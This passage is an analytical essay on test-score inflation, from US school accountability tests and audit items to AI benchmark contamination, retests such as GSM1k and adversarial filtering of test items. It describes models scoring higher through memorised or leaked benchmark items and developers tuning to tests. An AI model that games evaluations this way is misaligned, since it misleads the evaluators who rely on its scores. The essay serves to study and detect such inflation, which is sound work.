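Teachers seem to have known why scores rose. *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) reports a survey in which they credited their schools' first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills.

Kentucky's NAEP scores did rise later, and the dispute over that rise shows how much a result can depend on the sample. The fourth-grade reading average rose from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998, a gain of 5.9 points with a standard error of 2.1. Meanwhile, the share of pupils whom NAEP left out, mostly because of disabilities, grew from 3.9% to 8.9%. If the extra 5% would have scored 40 points below the rest, including them would have lowered the 1998 average by about 2 points, and the gain would no longer have been statistically significant.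 Lauress Wise estimated the effect of the exclusions from the results of KIRIS, which all Kentucky fourth-graders took. Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reported that the gain remained at its original size. KIRIS had a history of score inflation, but the analysis compared excluded pupils with similar pupils who took the same state test, so inflation that affected both groups equally would not have changed the result.

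Scores on the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) rose so quickly during the 1990s that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Pupils had to pass the test to graduate, and the results affected evaluations of teachers and principals. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) found that fourth-graders' reading scores on TAAS rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations between 1994 and 1998, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP, a national test, they rose by about 0.13 to 0.15, and pupils in the rest of the country improved by nearly as much. For comparison, the difference in third-grade reading scores between small and large classes in Tennessee was about 0.25 standard deviations.

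The result for fourth-grade mathematics was more encouraging. Texan pupils' NAEP scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, well above the national gain. TAAS gains were larger still, so the state test exaggerated the progress, but much of the progress was real. By eighth grade, there was little to distinguish Texas from the country as a whole. White pupils who were in fourth grade in 1992 and eighth grade in 1996 gained 56 NAEP points in mathematics in Texas and 54 nationally, and black pupils gained 50 in both. (NAEP tests a fresh sample each time, so these are the same year groups but not the same children.)

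On NAEP, white fourth-graders in 1998 scored a full standard deviation higher in reading than black fourth-graders, and the gap had widened slightly since 1994. On TAAS, the gap was about half that size and shrinking fast. A ceiling effect could explain some of the difference, because pupils who already had nearly full marks on TAAS could not pull further ahead. But a ceiling would also have held down the TAAS gains, so it cannot explain why they were so much larger than the NAEP gains.

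Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texan schools, a few weeks after the pupils had taken TAAS. Schools' averages on the three tests were strongly correlated with each other (0.71 to 0.88). But their averages on TAAS mathematics had a correlation of only 0.02 with their averages on the other mathematics test, so TAAS was useless for comparing these 20 schools. It still distinguished stronger pupils from weaker ones to some extent, since the correlation for individual pupils was 0.46. The schools were not a representative sample, and Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalise from them. They also said they didn't know why TAAS and NAEP diverged. Narrow preparation for TAAS was a plausible cause, since each year's questions closely resembled the previous year's.

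Another team at the same research organisation, RAND, had just praised Texas for its NAEP results, and Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* described the two reports as in direct conflict. They conflict less than that suggests, because the teams asked different questions. The first team, led by Grissmer, compared Texas's NAEP scores with other states' after adjusting for pupils' backgrounds. Klein's team asked whether gains on the state's own test showed up on NAEP. Texan schools could have been better than most even if the state test overstated how fast they were improving.

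In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005), the economist Brian Jacob studied a Chicago policy from 1996–97 that attached serious consequences to the city's test results. Scores on that test rose sharply, but the policy did not raise younger pupils' scores on the audit test, a low-stakes test run by the state. Jacob analyzed individual items and attributed the gains to test-specific skills and greater effort. Effort is hard to classify because a pupil who tries harder on the day knows no more mathematics than before, but the earlier score may have understated what that pupil could do.

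New York had one of the largest gaps. The average score on its eighth-grade mathematics test rose nearly seven times as much in the testing programme's first three years as the state's NAEP average did over the four years spanning that period. State officials accepted that the scores were misleading and promised less predictable tests. The ratio can exaggerate the problem because it becomes very large when the NAEP gain is close to zero. The difference between the two gains is a safer measure of how many points are in doubt.

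*Auditing for Score Inflation* reports smaller estimated effects than these for coaching for the SAT, an American college entrance test. Those estimates are also less reliable, because they compare pupils who chose coaching with pupils who didn't and adjust statistically for differences between the groups. Inflation in schools tends to be worst where the pressure is greatest. Several studies found that black, Hispanic and low-income pupils caught up with others on state tests but not on audit tests. Pupils just below the pass mark, whom schools often focus on, have also made extra progress on high-stakes tests without a matching improvement on low-stakes ones.

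### Reallocation and coaching

An audit gap doesn't show whether teachers produced it by reallocation, coaching or cheating. Reallocation can help pupils, for example if a test leads teachers to drop trivial material and spend the time on fractions. But it inflates scores when the neglected material matters too, and surveys have repeatedly found that many teachers spend less time on parts of the curriculum that count for little on the test.

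For example, pupils coached on Pythagoras's theorem may memorise ratios such as 3:4:5. These ratios are useful in tests because item writers favour whole-number sides, as pupils can't work out most square roots by hand. A pupil who sees a right-angled triangle with short sides of 6 and 8 can double 3:4:5 and answer 10. If the short sides are 5 and 7, the ratios don't help. The pupil has to know that the square of the longest side is 25 + 49 = 74, which makes the side about 8.6. An item like this, with a calculator allowed, would distinguish pupils who had learned the theorem from those who had learned only the ratios.

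Coaching can also teach genuine content. The preparation book that Koretz and Béguin quote teaches a "third side rule", that any two sides of a triangle add up to more than the third, because it often came up on the Massachusetts exam. But the exam's writers could have picked many other facts about triangles to represent the topic, and a pupil who knows only this rule will look better at geometry than they are.

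All of this depends on predictability, which Koretz emphasised in the Education Week interview. To inflate scores, teachers need to know something about this year's test as well as last year's. In an experiment that Koretz and Béguin cite, examinees found close variants of familiar mathematics items easier than items with the same content in a different style. An audit test that copies the original's style too closely will therefore miss inflation from coaching, but one that departs too far from it may be harder even for pupils who weren't coached.

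### Retesting AI models

AI researchers face the same choice when they write new items to an old specification. For example, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled pictures that researchers had been using for about a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could and did not select pictures that models got wrong. Models were less accurate on the new test sets than on the originals, by 3 to 15 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 for ImageNet.

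The comparison between models suggests that those drops do not reflect heavy inflation, though they would look like it in a school audit at a single date. Models that did better on the old test also did better on the new one, and their lead was slightly larger there. For example, if an older model fell from 70% to 58% and a newer one fell from 80% to 69%, the newer model's lead would grow from 10 points to 11. If researchers had spent years tuning models to the quirks of the old test, the newer model's lead should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder, even though they had tried to match the old ones. The drop disappeared on a version of the new ImageNet test made up of the pictures that human workers had most reliably matched to their labels.

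Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that the rankings held but call the specific accuracy figures "essentially meaningless" because small random changes can easily shift them. That goes too far. All the ImageNet models lost a similar amount, which a harder test would produce and random fluctuation would not. Their other warnings matter more for today's models. They cite later work in which accuracy on an original test and a recreated one was uncorrelated or even inversely related, and other work in which rankings were stable only among models with the same training data. Commercial language models do not share training data, so the ImageNet result gives little reason to expect their rankings to hold on a recreated test.

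The best-known retest for language models is GSM1k, which Zhang and colleagues described in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Human writers produced more than a thousand new word problems in the style of GSM8K without help from language models. To compare difficulty, the researchers checked that people solved the old and new problems at similar rates and that the solutions took similar numbers of steps. The ImageNet retest lacked such a check. Accuracy was up to about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Several model families, including Mistral and Phi, did worse on them at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text word for word also tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorisation was part of the cause.

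Every model could solve many problems it could not have seen, so the high GSM8K scores reflected real skill. But an 8-point gap is large enough to reverse the order of two models a few points apart. In this case, inflation was mostly a problem for comparing models from different developers, much as it was for comparing schools in Texas.

Writing a thousand matched problems is expensive, and the new problems can leak as easily as the first set. Another approach is to sort problems by date and compare a model's results on those published before and after its training ended. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain and colleagues, 2024) does this for programming problems. DeepSeek's coding models did markedly worse on problems that one competition site, LeetCode, published from about September 2023, close to the models' release, while the results of OpenAI's GPT models were fairly steady. Comparing models helps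 to separate leaks from difficulty, because all the models should have done worse if the problems had merely become harder. *MathArena* (Balunović and colleagues, 2025) tests models on mathematics competitions soon after they take place. It found strong signs that problems from the 2024 AIME had entered models' training data, but the best models also did impressively on competitions too recent to have leaked.

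*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares the pursuit of benchmark scores to exam-driven schooling. Its audit looks for signs of memory without using new questions. The researchers gave 12 models the same 100 questions from a public multiple-choice benchmark. In the clean condition, one copy of a model passes the question on as fully as it can to another copy, which answers without seeing the original. In the noisy conditions, between one and nine copies each delete part of the question, reword the rest and add irrelevant material, and the answering copy works from their combined output. Song and colleagues reason that damaged questions shouldn't produce better answers than intact ones unless the fragments trigger something the model learned from the benchmark.

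With one noisy copy, 5 of the 12 models beat their clean scores, and with eight copies, 10 did. With nine copies, 180 answers changed from wrong to right and 116 from right to wrong, an average gain of about 5 percentage points per model. Qwen3-Next-80B beat its clean score in all nine noisy conditions, but DeepSeek-Chat did so in only one.

Memory could explain these gains, but so could the number of copies. The clean condition used a single copy, so any mistake in passing on the question reached the answering model. Nine noisy copies are damaged in different places, and the answering model can piece the question together from what they have in common. Nine readings of a question might also contain useful hints about the answer. Song and colleagues recognise that the copies can complement one another but assume that the effect is small. Running nine clean copies would test that assumption,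 and running the whole procedure on newly written questions would test the role of memory directly. Until someone does so, the size of these gains does not measure inflation in the way that the GSM1k gap does.

### What counts as teaching to the test for a model

With AI models, the developer is in the teacher's position, and choosing training data is the equivalent of reallocation. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. If a model's accuracy rises by 10 percentage points in law and falls by 10 in chemistry, it gains about 176 correct answers and loses about 30. Its total score rises, although few people would say that it had become more knowledgeable overall.

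When schools reallocate time to tested material, they have to take it from something else, because the school day has a fixed length. Developers have budgets too, but they can often add training material for a benchmark without removing any, and material on one subject may help with another. Trying to raise a model's score could therefore leave its untested skills unharmed, or even improve them. Evaluators have to test for the losses that make reallocation so misleading in schools, rather than assume them.

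Coaching closely resembles "training on the test task", the term Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt use in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024) for training that draws on knowledge of a benchmark's tasks without using its actual questions. They argue that one family of models can seem better than another merely because its developers did more of this. Their remedy is to give every model the same additional training on relevant tasks before comparing them. No examiner could do this with schools, because every pupil in the country would have to take the same preparation course before being compared.

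Whether coaching a model is harmless depends on what the model will be used for. Skill at multiple-choice questions has little value to a pupil outside the exam hall, but Song and colleagues observe that deployed models often have to give the right answer in a fixed format to a standard prompt, so the skill is useful to them. In the earlier framework, the skill's inference weight is close to zero for the pupil but not for the model. A retest in an unfamiliar format could therefore understate how well the model would do at a job that uses the familiar format.

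Leaked items are a bigger problem for models than for pupils. A pupil can see this year's questions only if someone breaks the rules, but a model can pick up a benchmark's questions and answers from ordinary web pages without its developer knowing. The GSM1k pattern could come from this as easily as from deliberate tuning, so an audit gap is evidence that a score is too high but not that anyone meant to inflate it.

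Unlike school auditors, AI researchers can give the same model both tests as often as they like, so changes in enrolment and excluded pupils don't affect the comparison. Instead of differences in motivation, they have to consider differences in testing conditions, such as whether the model had the same tools and number of attempts on both tests. But retests of models usually compare scores at one date, so any difference in difficulty between the old and new items becomes part of the estimate. School audits mostly compare gains, which avoids part of this problem. AI researchers can do something similar by comparing how far different models' scores fall, as Recht and colleagues did, or by including a model whose training ended before the old test appeared. Any drop in that model's score on the new test must come from the items, because it had no chance to prepare for either test.

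### Do tests written for people measure the same thing in models?

Sühr and colleagues have a more basic objection to giving models human tests. They argue that an exam or a personality questionnaire relies on assumptions that its designers checked on a particular population of people. A model that takes the test will still get a score, but the score may not mean what it would for a person.

A test has what psychologists call measurement invariance if two examinees with the same ability have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. In the simplest case, the answer to item i is Xᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢξ + εᵢ, where ξ is the examinee's ability, aᵢ reflects how easy the item is, bᵢ is how strongly the answer depends on ability, and εᵢ is noise. Suppose half of a test is long multiplications and the other half is word problems. Pupils who are good at one tend to be good at the other,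 so both are reasonable signs of general ability in arithmetic. But an AI model with a calculator will get every multiplication right however badly it reasons, so for that model bᵢ is close to zero on half the test.

Audit studies are vulnerable to this objection. Auditors interpret a gap between two tests as inflation because experience with pupils leads them to expect that unprepared pupils would do about equally well on both. If skills are related differently in models than in people, a model could do worse on the audit test even if it hadn't been prepared for the first one. It could also do equally well on both tests while lacking an ability that they reliably indicate in people.

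Much of the evidence for the objection comes from personality questionnaires, where it is strongest. These typically include pairs of opposites, such as "is talkative" and "tends to be quiet", and reverse the scoring of one of them. A model that picks the same option every time therefore averages near the middle of the scale. Human averages are often near the middle too, between 2.89 and 3.66 on a five-point scale in one sample, so the model appears to have an ordinary human personality. A model can't get a high score on a mathematics test with open answers by repeating itself, because each answer is right or wrong.

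The objection is therefore serious for some conclusions and minor for others. Sühr and colleagues describe the risk of trusting a model with legal work because it did well on the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass. They mention three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI had invented. The exam may predict competence fairly well in people, who rarely invent cases, and poorly in models, which sometimes do. But they don't object to using benchmarks to rank models and track progress. A retest like GSM1k also doesn't depend on models being like pupils. It measures how often a model solves new word problems compared with old ones of the same kind, which is useful to know even if the model solves them in a way that no child would.

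## Trials of school tests changed to defeat preparation

Schools often have no suitable audit test. NAEP, for example, covers only three grades and does not run every year. Koretz and Béguin therefore proposed a "self-monitoring assessment", in which the test that counts consists mostly of items like those of earlier years but includes a few audit items. The same pupils answer both kinds of item at one sitting, so differences in who took the test can't explain a gap in scores between the two kinds, and differences in effort are much less likely to.

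### Audit items inside a live test

A content audit item covers material that matters to the domain but is regularly left out of the test. For example, New York's mathematics standards included inequalities that pupils solve by multiplying or dividing by a negative number, but the state had never tested them. An audit item might ask pupils to solve −2x < 6. The answer is x > −3, and a pupil who hasn't learned to reverse the inequality sign will write x < −3.

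A style audit item keeps the mathematics and changes how the question presents it. If a test has always shown linear relationships as graphs, the audit item might describe one in words. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Morley, Bridgeman and Lawless (2004) used items from the GRE, an admissions test for American graduate schools. Close variants of familiar items were easier than items that tested the same mathematics in another style. Items that looked like a familiar one but needed different mathematics were the hardest. Koretz and Béguin suggest that the familiar look may have distracted examinees from the content.

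Before writing audit items, examiners have to decide what the score is supposed to mean. If pupils' gains disappear when the format changes, and the format doesn't matter in itself, the score has overstated what they learned. Koretz and Béguin therefore criticise an expert panel that advised on using NAEP to check American states' results. The panel argued that any growth on NAEP should be enough to confirm growth on a state test, because the two tests might differ in format and difficulty.

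Examiners then look for patterns by comparing several years of the test and its scoring rules. Preparation books help because they show which patterns teachers are likely to know about. Repeated features are fairly easy to spot this way, but small omissions are harder because the examiner has to keep in mind everything the test could have covered.

Koretz and Béguin consider it impractical to make the whole test unpredictable, because examiners would have to write too many new tasks and would struggle to compare scores between years. A few audit items take much less work. They may also discourage narrow preparation, since teachers gain less from it if they expect some questions to break the pattern. But schools and officials want scores to rise, and audit items can only leave the reported gains unchanged or reduce them. Koretz and Béguin conclude that the approach needs either a change in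 policy or an independent body with no interest in higher scores.

### Why the gap is hard to interpret

Suppose pupils pass 75% of the ordinary items and 62% of the audit items. The 13-point gap could be inflation, or the audit items could be harder. If the test had included the same items in its first year, before teachers could prepare for it, examiners could use that year as a baseline. If the gap was 6 points then, it has since grown by 7, which would be good evidence of inflation.

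If examiners include audit items from the start, they don't yet know which features of the test will recur or which ones teachers will exploit. Teachers may also get used to the audit items. Koretz and Béguin suggest trying out several sets of audit items together in the first year and then rotating them. If examiners wait a few years instead, they can aim the audit items at patterns that teachers are known to use, but they have no baseline. Anchor items can't supply one, because teachers may have prepared pupils for those too.

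Examiners can also get a baseline by giving both kinds of item to pupils in another state, whose teachers have not prepared them for this test. But those schools have little reason to help and may teach a different curriculum. Their pupils may also skip items that look difficult. Koretz and Béguin knew of one high-school trial in which most pupils didn't attempt the hard questions that required written answers. If pupils in the other state skip the audit items, examiners will overestimate how hard those items are and underestimate the inflation.

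Without a baseline, researchers can still compare the gap between ordinary and audit scores across groups of pupils or schools. Suppose pupils whom teachers had a strong reason to coach pass 70% of ordinary items and 56% of audit items, a gap of 14 points, while other pupils pass 80% and 71%, a gap of 9. If both groups would have had the same gap without coaching, the extra 5 points suggest that coaching raised the first group's ordinary score more. Researchers can't tell from this comparison whether the other 9 points come from harder audit items or from inflation that affected everyone.

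Koretz and Barron had used this logic in their 1998 study of Kentucky, where the state reused some test items. They checked whether students in the schools with the fastest-rising scores did unusually badly on new items compared with reused ones. They found a modest relationship of this kind in three of four mathematics comparisons and none in reading. The new items had not been designed as audit items and often resembled the old ones, so coaching may have helped students with both.

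### Three pilots in New York

New York State was a good place to try audit items because the comparison with NAEP had already revealed severe score inflation. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* examined whether audit items would detect that inflation in the mathematics tests for the fourth, seventh and eighth grades.

They compared New York's standards with those of NAEP and Massachusetts, then sorted several years of test items by standard to see what recurred. Some audit items tested material in the NAEP or Massachusetts standards but not in New York's. Others tested New York standards that had never appeared on the state's test. The rest broadened material that the state did test. Some of these went slightly beyond a narrowly worded standard, such as one requiring pupils to "determine angle pair relationships" where a line crosses two parallel lines. Others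 stayed within a standard's wording but avoided the kind of question the state usually asked. Most audit items came from published tests, including NAEP and the Massachusetts and Pennsylvania state tests.

The researchers put six audit items into each version of the state's field test, which was run separately to try out new questions. Few pupils took each version, and they may not have tried hard because nothing depended on the result. The researchers therefore ran another trial inside the live test, in slots the state reserved for trying out questions. Many more pupils took part, with normal motivation, but each got only four audit items.

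In response to concerns about inflation, New York lengthened its tests and added questions on standards it had not tested before. In the third trial, the researchers treated these added questions as audit items. They now had very large samples of pupils and more audit items per pupil, but the state's contractor had chosen the questions, and nearly all of them covered only one of the four kinds of material.

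The researchers subtracted each pupil's proportion of correct answers on audit items from their proportion on ordinary items. They had no first-year baseline, so they tested whether this gap was larger for pupils whose scores were most likely to be inflated. The most important group had scored up to three marks below the "Proficient" level the year before. Schools were judged largely by how many pupils reached that level, so teachers had an obvious reason to concentrate on those just below it. The researchers also compared pupils by family income and ethnic group, because earlier studies had found more test preparation in schools serving poor and minority pupils.

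A gap based on four or six audit items is mostly noise. The researchers discarded every version of the test on which the gap had a reliability below 0.05, which removed nearly half of them. Even at 0.05, chance would account for 95% of the variation in the gap among pupils. The 13 remaining versions gave these results:

| Grade | Usable versions | Pupils just below the pass mark | Low-income pupils |
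|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 7 | Larger gap in all seven | Larger gap with the newly tested standards and in two of three live-test versions; no significant effect in the field test |
| Seventh | 2 | Larger gap in both | Larger gap with the newly tested standards; no significant effect in the field test |
| Eighth | 4 | Larger gap in one live-test version, none in the other; no clear pattern in the field test | Mostly small effects in the live test; no clear pattern in the field test |

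The fourth-grade result for pupils just below the pass mark was the strongest, statistically significant in all seven versions and at the 0.001 level in six. The effect of low income was much weaker, about a third as large in the trial with the newly tested standards. Comparisons between schools were less consistent. In the fourth grade, schools with more pupils just below the pass mark had significantly larger gaps in three of the four versions from the live test and the newly tested standards, but not in the field test.

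Discarding unreliable versions could have favoured positive results, because the gap is more reliable when it really differs among pupils. But most of the discarded versions also showed some positive relationship with being just below the pass mark, so noise is a plausible reason for many of the null results.

Some of the audit items may also have been too familiar. The researchers had changed many of them only slightly, to avoid irrelevant differences in difficulty. In most seventh-grade versions, pupils found the audit items barely harder than ordinary ones, which suggested to the researchers that these items were not working as an audit.

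The eighth-grade trial with the newly tested standards failed. Pupils who did well on the added questions also did well on the rest of the test, and the average gap between the two was small. Pupils also found the ordinary questions harder that year. The researchers suspected that the state had succeeded in making the whole eighth-grade test less predictable, so its ordinary questions no longer differed enough from the audit questions for the audit to work.

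### Another explanation for the positive results

The comparison assumes that any difference in difficulty between the two kinds of item affects all groups equally. The researchers thought this reasonable because many audit items differed from ordinary ones only in incidental ways. But they measured the gap between the two kinds in proportions of correct answers, and that gap can be larger for some pupils even without coaching.

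Suppose the audit items are slightly harder for everyone, so that each pupil's odds of answering correctly fall by 39%. A pupil who answers 50% of ordinary items correctly will get about 38% of audit items right, a gap of 12 points. One who answers 88% of ordinary items correctly will get about 82% right, a gap of 6 points. Pupils just below the pass mark could therefore have a larger gap than high scorers merely because the same change in odds lowers a score near 50% by more points than a score near 88%.

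The fourth-grade results fit this explanation as well as they fit coaching, because the audit items in that grade were clearly harder. The findings also changed little when the researchers widened the group to include pupils up to two marks above the pass mark. Teachers might have coached these pupils too, because they could easily have fallen below the mark the next year. But an effect caused only by pupils' position on the scale would also have appeared on both sides of the pass mark. Comparing pupils with similar overall scores but different amounts of coaching would separate the two explanations better.

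Other studies of individual items support the coaching explanation. *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era* (Jennings and Bearak, 2014), from the same research project, analysed tests from three states and found that pupils did better on standards that had made up a larger share of earlier tests. That fits reallocation, though teachers and examiners might also have emphasised the same standards because both thought them important.

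Changes over time are more informative, because an item's difficulty can't by itself explain why results on it improve faster than results on other items. A doctoral dissertation by Shen, cited in the paper on the New York pilots, found that schools, especially disadvantaged ones, improved more on items she classed as easier to teach. Earlier work on New York's mathematics tests, also cited there, found that black and Hispanic pupils narrowed the gap with white pupils mainly by improving on standards that appeared predictably. The evidence that pupils improve most on predictable material is fairly strong, but the pilots don't provide an estimate of how many points of inflation a test contains.

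The pilots were limited more by a shortage of audit items than by a shortage of pupils. For a better trial, the researchers recommend first finding out how teachers prepare pupils, instead of guessing from old tests, and then trying several audit versions of the same ordinary item. Giving different versions to different pupils would show how much novelty an item needs to work as an audit.

### Dropping items because pupils pass them

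An examiner chooses an audit item because it covers part of the domain. The item on inequalities belongs in the test because pupils are supposed to learn that material, and it would still belong there if they all solved it. Good results on it would be evidence that pupils had learned more than how to answer the familiar questions. In adversarial revision, by contrast, a correct answer from the adversary model is a reason to remove the item.

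The New York pilots did not fully follow this principle. The researchers avoided published items that most earlier examinees had answered correctly. They also removed three very easy items on the newly tested standards from each grade, fourth and eighth, because they expected results on those items to vary too little. After the field test, they replaced several eighth-grade audit items that had not worked well. These choices could make the audit items harder than the material they were meant to represent, which is another reason not to treat the raw gap as inflation. But the researchers still chose items from a map of the domain, and they did not make pupils' failure a condition for including an item.

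*Issues With Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Sinharay, Haberman and Zwick, 2010), a short reply to Koretz and Béguin, discusses computerised adaptive testing, in which the computer chooses each pupil's next item according to their earlier answers. This differs from adversarial revision because a pupil who passes an item keeps the credit for it, and the scoring allows for the difficulty of the items each pupil receives. Pupils who do well get harder questions but can still earn high scores.

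Publishers of school tests have also dropped items that most examinees pass. Popham (1999), in *Why Standardized Tests Don't Measure Educational Quality*, criticised how publishers build norm-referenced tests, which compare a pupil with a national sample. These tests need items that spread pupils out. Popham wrote that publishers usually remove items that 80% or more of pupils answer correctly, either at the first selection or when they revise the test. Pupils are likely to do well on the content teachers consider most important, because teachers put most effort into it. The test will therefore contain less of that content the better it is taught.

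Suppose a test has equal numbers of items on fractions and probability, and about half of pupils answer each item correctly. Schools then improve their teaching of fractions until 85% of pupils answer those items correctly. If the publisher replaces the fractions items with probability items that half of pupils answer correctly, the average score will be about the same as before the improvement. Anyone judging schools by that score would miss the progress in fractions.

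Koretz answers this kind of criticism well in *Measuring Up*, using the vocabulary test described earlier. An examiner choosing among college applicants would learn nothing from asking them to define "bath" or "carpet", because they all know these words. Leaving such words out makes room for words that reveal existing differences between applicants, rather than creating them. A test meant to rank pupils therefore loses little without Popham's discarded items.

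Publishers can also fix each topic's share of the test in advance, as in the earlier four-skill example, and replace the easy fraction items with harder ones. But if nearly all pupils had mastered basic addition of fractions, it could still disappear from the test, leaving only less familiar problems.

Popham's objection is therefore strongest when people use a norm-referenced test to judge how well schools teach, because items that most pupils pass are then evidence of successful teaching. Those items are necessary for measuring what pupils have learned, even though they aren't needed to rank pupils.

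Norm-referenced selection is also milder than adversarial revision. The publisher discards items that most pupils in a large trial passed, so nearly everyone loses credit for items they could do. Filtering items against one model disadvantages that model in particular.

### Falls and recoveries after a new exam

Scores often fall when a new exam replaces a familiar one, even if the examiner has not selected items that pupils fail. They recover over the next few years as teachers and pupils get used to the new exam, so repeated changes of test produce a sawtooth pattern on a graph. Linn (2000), in *Assessments and Accountability*, drew attention to this pattern in American results. The unnamed district described earlier is a clear case, since its mathematics scores fell when it changed tests and recovered within three years.

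Ofqual, England's exam regulator, looked for the same pattern in *An Investigation into the 'Sawtooth Effect' in GCSE and AS / A Level Assessments* (2016). GCSEs and A levels are the main exams that pupils take at about 16 and 18. Ofqual studied grade boundaries, the marks needed for each grade, because its policy is to keep the proportion of pupils receiving each grade roughly stable when year groups are of similar ability. If pupils get more marks as an exam becomes familiar, examiners raise the boundaries. Ofqual found that performance tended to improve for about three years after a reform before settling down.

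For example, if pupils needed 60 marks for a grade in the first year and 64 in the third, performance may have risen by 4 marks even though the proportion getting the grade stayed the same. The policy protects the first pupils to take a new exam from losing grades because it is new. But a rising boundary could also mean the later papers were easier, so Ofqual had to look for a pattern across many subjects.

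The recovery can have several causes. Teachers may learn to cover the new curriculum better, which is a real improvement. Pupils may stop losing marks to unfamiliar instructions or formats, which would mean the first scores were too low. Schools may also learn to prepare narrowly for the new exam, which would make the later scores too high. Grade boundaries don't show which of these happened. The American district's retest with its old test gave stronger evidence that part of the difference came from inflation, not just unfamiliarity.

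A fall in scores after a test is revised is therefore weak evidence about ability, and so is the rise that follows. Replacing questions without regard to what test-takers can pass can produce both, if the new questions look different enough from the old ones. When the new questions are chosen because test-takers fail them, that selection also lowers scores.

### Rewarding rank on a new test each year

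If the main worry is that teachers coach pupils for a familiar test, another option is to use a completely new test every year and stop trying to measure gains on it. Barlevy and Neal (2012) proposed such a system for teacher bonuses in *Pay for Percentile*. It groups pupils from many schools who have similar past results. At the end of the year, they all take a new test, and each receives a percentile within their group. A teacher's bonus depends on their pupils' average percentile.

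Suppose a teacher has three pupils who start at low, middle and high levels, and they finish at the 70th, 50th and 60th percentiles among pupils who started at a similar level. The teacher's average is 60. The low starter adds more to the bonus than the high starter, even though the high starter's test score may be far higher. Teachers therefore have a reason to help pupils at every level, not just those close to a pass mark.

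Only the order of pupils within each group matters. If the new test is harder and everyone scores 20 marks lower, the percentiles don't change. Examiners don't need to reuse items or put the old and new tests on one scale, so teachers can't raise their bonuses by drilling pupils on old items. Barlevy and Neal prove that, under certain conditions, a bonus of the right size also leads teachers to give each pupil the socially best amount of effort.

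The system works against coaching only if the new tests are unpredictable. A new test can also change the ranking by weighting some skills more than others, even if it is no harder overall. Ranking removes the need for a common scale but doesn't ensure that the items cover the domain.

Ranks also can't show whether pupils as a whole are learning more. If every pupil improves equally, the average percentile stays at about 50. Barlevy and Neal therefore recommend measuring overall progress with a separate test that has no consequences for teachers. That test can reuse some items each year with less risk that teachers will prepare pupils for them.

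## Experiments that select AI test items against chosen models

AI researchers can make several versions of a test from one pool of questions, each time filtering out the questions that a different model answers correctly. They can then score every model on every version to see how much the results depend on which model was used for filtering.

### One pool filtered against 18 models

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) selected test items against the language models of their day, the largest of which had 1.5 billion parameters. They used four existing tests. In MNLI and SNLI, a model classifies whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

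Their filter, AFLite, uses the adversary model's internal representations of the questions rather than its answers. The researchers first train the adversary on a small part of the training data (a tenth of it for MNLI and SNLI) and record how it represents each question internally, as a list of numbers. They then train many simple classifiers to predict the right answer from those numbers, each on a different random part of the training questions. Every classifier predicts the answers to the test questions, which it has not seen. The filter removes a question if the share of classifiers that get it right reaches a set threshold. With a threshold of 75%, for example, it would remove a question that 80 of 100 classifiers got right and keep one that 60 got right.

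The filter also removes the easiest training questions, so the classifiers in the next round learn from harder ones. It stops when there are too few easy training questions left to remove, or when the training set has shrunk to a chosen size. In most cases, the first round removed more than half of the test questions.

Phang and colleagues used each of 18 models in turn as the adversary and scored all 18 on every resulting test. They scored separate copies of the models, trained on the full training data. An adversary's score was therefore not automatically zero, as it would have been if they had used the same answers to filter the items and to score the model.

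On the full MNLI test, most models scored between 80% and 90%. When the strongest model, a version of DeBERTa, was the adversary, no model scored above 45% on the questions that remained, where guessing would give about 33%. All four tests generally got harder as the adversary got stronger, but the weakest models did slightly better on three of them. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models rely on simple rules of thumb. Filtering with a weak adversary leaves the questions on which those rules give wrong answers. A strong adversary can answer many of those questions, so filtering with it removes them.

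The ranking of the models also changed with the adversary. On MNLI and SNLI, filtering with the stronger adversaries scrambled the ranking. On the two tests of common sense, strong models mostly stayed ahead of weak ones, but the exact order still varied. Almost every model fell several places when it shared a base model with the adversary. The exception was the weakest, which already ranked last, and no model rose.

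### Noise near guessing level

Phang and colleagues offer a less damaging explanation for the scrambled order. As the adversary gets stronger, more of the remaining questions are too hard for all the models, so they answer more or less at random. All 18 models ended up between about 35% and 45% on the hardest versions of MNLI and SNLI. If 500 questions remained, each score would have a standard error of about 2 points, while neighbours in the ranking would be about 0.6 points apart on average, so models would change places even if the filter favoured none of them.

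Noise of this kind would have raised some models in the middle of the table and lowered others. No model rose, so this noise does not explain the penalty for sharing a base with the adversary.

The filter was also more likely to keep disputed questions. Five people had labelled each test question in MNLI and SNLI, and the majority answer was scored as correct. These people had agreed strongly about the questions removed in the first round, but the stronger the adversary, the less they had agreed about the questions that survived. If three of the five chose "implies" and two chose "neither", a model that answers "neither" gets no credit, even though two people gave the same answer.

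Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the disputed questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They suggest collecting more labels for these questions and scoring models on how well they predict the split in people's answers. Using several adversaries together might spread the penalty more evenly, but it would not solve this problem, because every adversary selected disputed questions.

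### Questions written against a live model

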